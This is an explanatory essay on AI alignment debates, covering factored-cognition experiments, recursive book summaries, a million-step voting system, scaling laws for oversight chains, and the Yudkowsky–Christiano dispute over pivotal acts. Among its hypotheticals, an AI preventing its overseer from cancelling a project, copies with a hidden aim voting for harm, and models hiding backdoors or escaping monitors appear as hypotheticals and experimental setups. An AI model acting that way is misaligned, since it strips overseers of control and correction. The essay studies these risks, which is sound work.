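Ought, a nonprofit research lab, studied how to divide thinking among people. One project listed in Ought's *Factored Cognition* is relay programming, in which programmers take turns working on a mathematical puzzle. Suppose each turn lasts ten minutes, and the puzzle is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged into exactly four other cubes. If one programmer would need five hours, 30 programmers would have the same total time. But each newcomer has to read what the others left. If reading takes four minutes, the job needs 50 people, and if it takes all ten, the job can't be finished however many people take part.

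A second project came closer to testing oversight. Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations to undermine the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, such as one small claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

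The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. An overseer could tolerate that pattern, because most of the errors are rejections of good proposals, which Christiano was willing to accept.

But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the results. Under that rule, a step passed if nearly all the judges gave it at least a 23% chance. Under a more ordinary rule, which required about three-quarters of the judges to give a step at least a 50% chance, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%. The researchers called the method brittle. They also couldn't tell whether two-level arguments worked better than one-level arguments, and Christiano's plan depends on added levels helping.

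Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear (one character had graduated from college), but no short quotation did. In another argument, all the smaller claims looked relevant but none supported the main one. The judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

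These judges were in much the same position as Yudkowsky's clerks, except that they knew some arguments might be bad and had the job of finding them, which helped. But the arguments were very short, and the experts who defended false claims weren't much cleverer than the judges.

### Summaries of whole novels

At OpenAI, Christiano helped manage a project that applied the approach to a practical task, summarizing books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time, to summarize short passages of a novel, then summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two attempts. They didn't have to read the book. Reading it would have made each judgment of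 a full summary more than 50 times as expensive.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had never encountered. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and it summarized whole books less well than it summarized individual passages.

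Errors had accumulated with each level of summarizing. If each summary keeps 80% of what matters in its input, four levels keep about 41%. The raters couldn't correct this, because they compared each summary only with the text the model was given, and a summary could be faithful to notes that were wrong. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model, which had only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage.

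The tree of summaries lets an overseer who doubts a statement in the final summary trace it to the passage it came from, but it doesn't help her notice what was left out. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a mystery in which an early detail turns out to matter only at the end, and of resentment that builds through hints too small to appear in any chapter's summary. A harmful purpose spread across many harmless-looking steps could be lost from the summaries in the same way.

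The project tested only part of Christiano's plan. A fixed rule divided the books, and the researchers didn't train a final model to summarize a book in one step. Later language models could read a whole novel at once, which removed the need to divide it. The wider problem still remains for any work too large for one overseer to follow.

### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued that dividing up problems is a poor foundation for alignment. He accepted that some work divides well, as in factories and in markets with many interchangeable products. But people can't divide every problem, and a plan that relies on dividing needs to work on nearly every part of the job. Suppose a project has 50 essential parts and people have an independent 95% chance of finding a good way to divide each one. The chance that they succeed with all 50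 is about 8%.

Wentworth's main evidence was how human organizations perform. Christiano expected teams of AI copies to do better, because copies wouldn't have conflicting interests or compete for credit. Wentworth had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. He thought much of the difficulty was finding out which work is valuable and who got it right. A commenter described a shared house early in the covid pandemic where the housemates trusted one another to be honest but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They eliminated most of that negotiation by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home.

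He also thought a large group could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. A worker near the bottom might ignore the assigned question and reply with a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Whoever receives the message may find it convincing and pass it on. If one answer in 100,000 is like this, a group of a million produces ten such messages, and a group of a billion produces 10,000. The messages that reach the top are the ones people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are true. Christiano had worried about ideas that spread this way, and Wentworth's version explains why adding workers could make the problem worse.

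Critics replied that companies regularly accomplish things no individual could, so the drawbacks of coordination can't usually outweigh the benefits. AI copies also have an advantage over employees, because developers can train one model to follow an elaborate procedure and then copy it, while 10,000 people would each need training. One defender of the research added that nobody had expected a few people without special tools to solve hard textbook exercises in short shifts. Success would have been strong evidence for the plan, but failure would be weak evidence about larger groups with better methods.

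That fairly explains why early failures didn't refute Christiano, though it also means they can't have supported him. Wentworth's argument about organizations is suggestive, but experiments with AI systems are better evidence because human organizations differ from teams of copies in so many ways.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In 2025, language models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

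Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, and gave each agent a single move. An agent received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the new positions, which went to the next agent. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

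The required lead has a large effect. Suppose each vote is right with probability p = 0.99, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins by three, it has received three more votes than the wrong one. Reversing every vote would make the wrong answer win by three, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of (0.99/0.01)³. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. For a required lead of k over s steps, the chance of making no mistake is

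(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With a million steps, this gives:

| Required lead | Odds against a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,000 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 102 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, compared with 3.1 for a lead of three, so about a third more votes raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. In the actual experiment, the model made an error about once in 1,000 answers. At exactly that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and the system did finish without one.

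The calculation depends on dividing the task finely. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 1,000 moves without an error in about one attempt out of 23,000, so voters would hardly ever agree on a correct answer. It also depends on already knowing how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent a strategy that determines the right move, and said they were testing execution and not insight. Two good plans for protecting a town from floods could differ in every sentence, and counting identical votes wouldn't reveal that both were good. The researchers also had agents propose ways to split the multiplication of large numbers, and had other agents vote on the proposals. They called the early results promising.

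Independence is just as important, because more voting makes the group more likely to choose whichever answer the model favors, even a wrong one. Suppose that, at one unusual step, the model prefers a wrong answer 60% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes makes the group choose that answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98%.

In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, each run twice, the model never got the same step wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that confused answers tended to be long or badly formatted. Discarding those answers barely changed the average error rate but reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

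### Mistakes and deliberate harm

Voting filters out mistakes because agents tend to make different ones. But if every agent is a copy of a model with the same hidden aim, the copies can all vote for the same harmful action. A low average error rate also gives no protection against such a model, which could behave perfectly for 999,999 steps and do harm at the one where it would succeed.

Harm is also harder to define. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses the same puzzle and counts only three kinds of move as bad: taking a disk from under another, placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and putting a disk back where it was. No list this short covers all the ways a flood plan or a new drug could hurt people.

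Meyerson and colleagues argue that their approach should still be safer than building ever more intelligent models. Small agents with narrow jobs are easier to confine and inspect, and independent agents have fewer chances to conspire. This is a real advantage, since a model given only the positions of 20 disks has very little information it could use to scheme.

The same narrowness would keep it from noticing what the disks were for. Accurate voting would even make Yudkowsky's clerks better at flooding the town, because it would prevent arithmetic mistakes that could disrupt the schedule.

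So the experiment helps most where people already have a plan they understand and lack only reliable workers to carry it out. Models that are each well below G can then do more together than any could alone. If finding the plan is the hard part, as Yudkowsky expects of a pivotal act, the group needs an agent that can find it and an overseer that can judge it.

### Chains of overseers

Christiano expected an overseer never to be far behind the AI it was training. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it:

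- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads two AIs' arguments for opposite answers to a question and picks a side.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

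The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead has 10 to 1 odds of winning. Each model had one score for general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. With these scores, they could estimate how much greater general ability helps in each role.

The results varied by game. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

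Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance that every step in a chain would succeed if the final AI were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With the best number of steps for each game, the chance was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It was 51.7% in Debate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time in that game. The chances fell further as the gap grew.

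Their model also shows when a chain is worth having. Suppose ability helps both roles equally, and let A be the overseer's advantage, in points, over an opponent of the same general ability. If a chain of n steps covers a total gap of D, then at each step the opponent is ahead by D/n − A, and the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)).

The whole chain succeeds only if every step does. For a gap of 1,200 points:

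| Steps | A = 800 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.01% |

When an overseer is much better at catching an equally capable trainee than the trainee is at fooling it, seven steps with a small capability gap at each turn near-certain failure into probable success. Without that advantage, smaller gaps don't help, because each step is close to an even contest and the chain fails if the overseer loses any of them.

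Amplification is supposed to provide that advantage by giving the overseer many assistants. The games mostly left this out, because every Guard except the villagers in Mafia worked alone. The low percentages are therefore stronger evidence against chains of unaided overseers than against Christiano's plan. To apply the model to his plan, someone would have to measure how many points a team of assistants adds, and whether that gain persists as the AI systems become more capable.

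The percentages may also be too high or too low for other reasons. The models played only single steps, and the results for chains were calculated by assuming that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next. The Houdinis were deceptive because the researchers told them to be, and their backdoors were often obvious to people.

A more basic difficulty is that, in the calculation, an AI that loses to its Guard becomes the next trusted Guard. But when a Guard wins by finding a backdoor, it shows that the other AI writes backdoors, which gives developers little reason to trust that AI. They would have to retrain it and then find out whether it had stopped writing backdoors or had only learned to hide them better.

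## 2021 to 2022: Which tasks are said to be out of reach

Teams and chains of approved systems might raise G, but how far it has to rise depends on how demanding the work is. Yudkowsky argued that the work is very demanding, mostly in online discussions in late 2021 and in *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. Christiano and others replied that he had picked the wrong tasks.

### What counts as a pivotal act

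Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice he means an act that resolves the danger from AI or greatly improves the odds. The term originally also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity. In November 2021 he agreed to reserve it for the good cases because researchers kept needing a word for those alone.

He compares the future to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that makes the dealer 1% slower is neither. His examples of achievements that aren't pivotal include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock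 market and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky keeps the definition narrow on purpose. Suppose someone applies for an AI safety grant to study whether self-driving trucks will cause unemployment. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile, and that hostile countries would find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but arguments like this can connect almost anything to AI safety. Yudkowsky expected the money to fund papers that people already knew how to write.

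A commenter pointed out in 2022 that the narrow definition excludes the question of which small changes would together alter the outcome. Suppose fifty separate efforts each remove 5% of whatever risk remains. None of them is pivotal, but together they would leave 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the original risk. This assumes that the efforts reduce different parts of the risk. Fifty efforts that all make careful developers more careful would not reduce the risk from a developer who ignores them.

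### Three tasks and what an overseer would have to judge

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. To do this, an AI would have to design microscopic machines and release them into the open air all over the Earth, where they would find and melt the chips without harming people or anything people depend on. Commenters doubted that this would be enough, because ordinary processors can also run AI programs, and chip designers could disguise new chips as something the machines would spare.

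An overseer could easily decide whether she wanted the chips destroyed, but would find it much harder to tell whether a particular machine would destroy only chips wherever the wind might carry it. Repeated trials wouldn't settle the question, because people would notice the first failed attempt and there would be no chance to make many more.

Bombing the chip factories would be much simpler, but one participant in the 2021 discussions said it wouldn't be pivotal because people would have rebuilt them a generation later. Another replied that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to work on alignment. So whether an act is pivotal depends partly on how soon the danger would otherwise arrive.

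Nanotechnology, which the GPU plan requires, is also Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone. In both cases, the AI has to predict how large numbers of new molecules will behave together in conditions that nobody has tried. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. They asked less often after DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 learned to do it. Such programs also let an overseer check a protein's predicted shape without relying on the AI that proposed the protein, but knowing the shapes of a thousand proteins isn't enough to know what they will build.

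A gentler proposal is to copy people. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them on computers at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each would have about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but he counts the act as pivotal because it would give them a large speed advantage in their race with the rest of the world. Rob Bensinger of MIRI liked a version with thousands of fast copies, who could also watch AI projects around the world and intervene before any became dangerous.

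The overseer would then have to judge whether the copies were faithful. She could interview one, but a copy with slightly altered values might know what the original would have said. It would also have more than a year of its own time to think during an hour's conversation.

In all three tasks, the overseer is in the same position as the town's engineer with the pump schedules, unless a team of assistants can divide up what she can't follow.

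### The argument that no weak act exists

Yudkowsky thinks that nothing much easier would work. Points 5, 6, 7 and 11 of *AGI Ruin*, with some help from point 4, make up the following argument:

1. A safe but weak AI leaves other developers free to build a dangerous one. Two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to.
2. Someone therefore has to use AI to stop the others while few groups have it.
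3. People can't stop the others now, because the others are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. So the AI must do things that its makers couldn't have worked out for themselves.
4. An AI that can do such things is no longer safe merely because it is weak.
5. Its makers can't let it practice the real act a million times. Its skill has to carry over from cheap, safe exercises to a very different situation, and so does its good behavior.

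A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky says nobody has named one because none exists. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Step 3 of the argument moves too quickly, because people can fail to do something for lack of time as well as lack of knowledge. Suppose a country's power stations, hospitals and banks run on a billion lines of code, and an expert can carefully inspect 50 lines an hour. Inspecting it all would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for 10,000 experts. No government has that many to spare, but one could run 10,000 copies of an AI no cleverer than a single expert, and an overseer could check any part of the work she liked. This wouldn't by itself stop a rival from building a dangerous AI, which is the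 objection Yudkowsky would raise. But it shows that an AI can do something people can't do now without having ideas they can't follow.

### Christiano's replies

Later the same month, Christiano (2022) accepted much of Yudkowsky's case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that people would almost certainly lose control of the future if an extremely powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal.

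Christiano argued that aligned systems could convince people of the danger by demonstrating it, and could help with alignment research. They could also use up what he called "free energy", roughly the easy opportunities, such as badly defended computers, that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Yudkowsky's examples place a very powerful AI in the world of 2022, but Christiano expected that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research.

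He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected systems to start proposing ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes in small ways, well before any system could double the pace of AI research.

He answered the argument about practice by saying that developers would train AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects. Many people would take part at first, and fewer over time. To design a new kind of battery, for example, one system might learn to predict how well a material conducts electricity and another to plan experiments, each with thousands of chances to practice. Nobody would have practiced the whole project, so this works only if small skills add up to large ones without some unfamiliar ability taking over. Yudkowsky and Christiano had already argued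 about whether that is possible when they discussed the one-day workers.

Christiano also disputed how difficult the overseer's job would be. He wrote that in practical research, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". This is a strong reply for a battery, which people can test by charging and discharging it a thousand times. It is weaker when people must check that a machine does one thing and nothing else, as with the Rubik's Cube program that might also send out signals.

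Another objection was political. A lab powerful enough to destroy everyone's chips could also dictate to every government, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought ordinary political persuasion was unlikely to produce strict controls on computing, but he gave it a better chance of working than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. Yudkowsky conceded part of the objection in the 2021 discussions, saying he couldn't picture the owners of the big AI labs, or their governments, knowingly going along with any pivotal act.

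### Keeping up with unaligned AI

In a separate comment, Christiano wrote that he instead wanted AI to run factories, write software, manage armies, help negotiate and enforce agreements between labs, forecast risks from new technology, and make policy. He summed up the good outcome as "like humans but faster". These systems would have to be competitive, meaning about as good at such jobs as unaligned AI, so that people could hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely.

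This changes what T measures. For Yudkowsky, T is the fixed amount of capability that one enormous act requires, while for Christiano it starts low and rises as unaligned AI improves. Suppose unaligned systems gain 10 points of capability a year and approved systems gain 8. If they start level, the approved systems are 10 points behind after five years, and people are safe only if there are enough additional approved systems to make up for the gap. G therefore has to keep rising too, so a method of oversight that works for one generation of AI isn't enough.

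Bensinger replied that competitive systems wouldn't solve the problem. He thought that even if people could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die, because equal capability doesn't help when attackers have the advantage. Defenders would have to stop every plague, for example, because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

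How much this matters depends on the size of the attackers' advantage and how outnumbered they are. Suppose each dollar of attack takes a certain number of dollars to counter, and each side spends in proportion to its share of the world's AI systems.

| Cost of countering $1 of attack | Share of AI systems the defenders need |
|---|---|
| $1 | 50% |
| $10 | 91% |
| $100 | 99% |
| $1,000 | 99.9% |

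Christiano's plan works easily in the first two rows, since he imagined that most people would be on the defending side. In the last row, a single rogue company might cause disaster. Nobody knows which row is right, and attackers can choose the weapon that favors them most.

Christiano thought the balance would shift gradually. He objected to Bensinger's suggestion that misaligned systems might "just happen" to find no way of killing everyone, because people could say the same of terrorists. He expected states to respond to new weapons with better defenses, then with laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually with a strong world government. He also measured time by how much thinking gets done, so if AI systems that represent human interests did a century's worth of thinking in five years, institutions would have a century's worth of help in adapting. That seems too generous to institutions,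 because voters and parliaments wouldn't think any faster, but it is a fair answer to the worry that governments would face future weapons with only today's advice.

One commenter traced the disagreement to the speed of AI progress. If one system could outgrow the rest of the world very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), the weaker aligned systems built before it would hardly matter, and somebody would need to act first. If progress is gradual, slightly weaker systems will already have taken most of the easy opportunities by the time a powerful one arrives. Another commenter added that even a pivotal act would then require an AI that could compete with those weaker systems.

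### Sharing the work among many actors

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted the large change that Yudkowsky called for, but didn't want one group to make it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) quoted and agreed with Yudkowsky's argument that no weak pivotal act exists. He took it as a reason for no lab to attempt that change alone. He proposed that states and companies each carry out part of a pivotal process.

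Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices would emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Different groups would design the devices, build them and install them in different countries. Critch asked readers to assume that this would be enough, because his point was about who would do the work. A lab that plans to destroy its rivals' chips frightens them into racing to act first. It also has to hire people willing to attack other companies, and its managers might reasonably worry about what else those people would do.

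Yudkowsky answered in the comments by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would run the world dictatorship in charge of the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be open about how frightening such plans are, and that vagueness makes a plan sound less frightening than it is.

Other commenters tried to fill in the details and found that the hardest part was recognizing a rogue AI. A crude detector would either shut down harmless computers everywhere or miss the AI, depending on how readily it acted. An accurate detector might go out of date if nobody updated it, but each update would give an AI another chance to tamper with it. A commenter who worked on secure systems suggested keeping the central computer off the internet and having people review every alarm, but he admitted that the detector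 could still fail without anyone hacking it.

Sharing the work therefore lowers T for some jobs more than others. Installing the devices takes many people but little intelligence. The detector has to recognize the most intelligent AI anyone has built, no matter how many countries share the work.

Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an option but worried that extra steps and participants would slow down the most careful projects. He estimated that, if humanity was saved, there was roughly a 2 to 5% chance that a pivotal process would be how it happened. A commenter who preferred gradual change gave nearly the same estimate for planned pivotal acts. Much of their disagreement came from different expectations about sudden jumps in AI, which neither could test at the time.

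People could also lower T by agreement. If governments jointly stopped the development of dangerous AI, no AI would have to stop it for them. MIRI later put its hopes in such an agreement, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. This is consistent with *AGI Ruin*, whose claim about weak acts covers only acts that people need an AI to perform.

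### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Neither side could point to an AI that did important original research in 2022, but both could by late 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

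Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement forecasters were predicting 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and choosing the real problem that resembled it. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

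It was one of many such results. The mathematician Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. That day OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is intractable in general. In November it released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which covers problems such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that meets dietary requirements. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes grows moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

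In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Experts had once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate they would pass 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, in just under two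 years. A project that takes thousands of people several years would still be far longer, so developers would have to divide it up, as Christiano expected.

Models did worse at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

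### What the results say about T

Christiano was right that AI would speed up research before it could overwhelm humanity. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If T is the capability needed to help researchers greatly, AI systems have reached it in mathematics and programming.

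But Christiano also needs safe systems to keep up with unsafe ones. If AI lets developers build stronger AI twice as fast, his T also rises twice as fast.

The results don't refute Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists. None of them stops anyone from building a dangerous AI, and the Riemann hypothesis was on his list of achievements that aren't pivotal. In November 2026 he nevertheless called the proof the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because he thought the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the company could soon make some that is. Williams raises the alternative possibility that skill at mathematics doesn't extend far beyond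 abstract subjects, and that models can solve the hardest problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

The proof is better evidence about the argument from practice. Nobody could have trained a model by letting it prove the Riemann hypothesis a million times, so Claude must have applied what it learned from other problems to a much harder one. This is roughly what Christiano predicted, and it also supports Yudkowsky's view that a general ability to solve problems extends to problems nobody practiced. However, mathematics was an unusually favorable case because a program could check every step of the hardest proof as reliably as the easiest, and designers of nanomachines would have no such program.

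The software proofs come closest to a useful task that overseers can manage. They make computers more secure, which uses up some of the free energy that Christiano worried about. As with the provability oracle, people needn't trust the AI that wrote the proofs, but they must check that each theorem states what they care about. A program proven never to display a password could still leak it through the time it takes to respond. Nobody knows how to write the theorem for a plan to protect the world from dangerous AI.

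### Why they leave G where it was

None of these feats shows that an agent limited to approved actions can be both strong and safe. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. This training is based on outcomes, so a correct proof earns the reward even if an overseer would not have approved of how the model found it. The results show how capable systems trained this way can become, which is not what G measures.

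Good behavior by a system trained this way doesn't settle the matter either. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thinks humanity was lucky that superhuman research arrived before AI that could act widely in the world on its own. He describes Claude as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised for weeks, and notes that it could have told Alpöge the problem was too hard without being caught. This is mild evidence that a very capable model can behave well at mathematics, although Snider infers part of it from the absence of news to the contrary. It can't show that approval made the model behave well. To find out, developers would have to reward a system for steps that its overseers endorse in advance, then see how much of the mathematics it could still do.

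## 2021 to 2026: Whether the ability to plan defeats approval

Yudkowsky doesn't expect approval to keep an AI safe once it can do work as hard as a pivotal act. He thinks an AI that can find plans for very hard goals must search for actions that lead to the right result, and that the same search will find ways around its overseers. He defended this view in two long online discussions that MIRI hosted in 2021, one with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in September and one with Rohin Shah in November. Both accepted much of the argument, but neither thought it ruled out an AI that was safe and useful.

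### The overseer as one more obstacle

Yudkowsky calls choosing actions by their predicted results "consequentialism", a use unrelated to the ethical theory. His example is a cat that catches a mouse from many different starting positions. Something about the cat must therefore be finding movements that end with a caught mouse, though no single part of its brain has to do all the searching.

A plan for a hard goal also has to work when things go wrong. Suppose an AI is managing the building of a bridge, and a flood, a late steel delivery, and a decision by the overseer to cancel each have an independent 10% chance of stopping the project.

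| Plan | Chance that the bridge gets built |
|---|---|
| Prepare for nothing | 73% |
| Prepare for the flood and the late steel | 90% |
| Prepare for both and prevent the overseer from canceling | 100% |

An AI that ranks plans only by their chance of success will choose the last one, because it treats the overseer, like the weather, as one more factor that affects whether a plan succeeds.

Nate Soares of MIRI compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The laser needs ways to refocus in fog and to correct for mirrors in its path. People who shut the AI down are like the fog, and people who change its goal are like the mirrors. These people want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference, which Soares considered a very unnatural request.

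The designers could count cancellation as a success, so that the AI has no reason to prevent it. But then the AI can get a perfect score by making no preparations and provoking the overseer into canceling. Soares said that MIRI's attempts to solve this problem had produced designs with similar faults, including AIs that had a reason to persuade people to shut them down.

An approval-directed agent should reject the plan that prevents cancellation, because the overseer would disapprove of it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI selected for getting people to click "approve" is still searching for a result, which is the click. This is a good objection to an agent that tries to obtain high ratings later, but it is weaker against one guided by the overseer's present approval.

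Yudkowsky also argued that the plan itself would be dangerous whatever the AI's reasons for choosing it, because a plan that works pushes the world toward a particular outcome. An overseer can judge that outcome only if she understands the plan.

### Plans for people to read

Ngo suggested an AI that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference between an AI that sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and one whose user retypes the sequence into an email. He was concerned with how the AI had chosen the sequence.

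Ngo then described an AI that plans for hypothetical situations. It would reason about how to reach a goal, but it wouldn't choose its words to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer if anyone could build it. He objected that a user could describe the real world as the hypothetical situation, and that this might take one line of code. A plan that would corrupt its readers in the hypothetical situation might also corrupt its real readers.

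That shows how easily people could put such an AI to dangerous use. It doesn't show that the AI would want to deceive them, because describing the real world to it changes the problem it is solving but leaves its reasons for solving it the same.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalized dialogue with John Wentworth, gives a different reason to worry about written plans. Of all the plans that would cure cancer, most involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because specifying what people value takes much more information than specifying a general pursuit of resources.

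Suppose that one workable plan in 1,000 is harmless, and that an overseer rejects 99% of the harmful ones. If she reads 1,000 workable plans chosen at random, she approves the harmless one and about ten harmful ones, so most of the plans she approves are harmful even though her judgment is good.

However, a trained AI proposes plans like the ones people have endorsed, so the proportion of harmful plans among its proposals depends on its training and can't be predicted by counting all possible plans.

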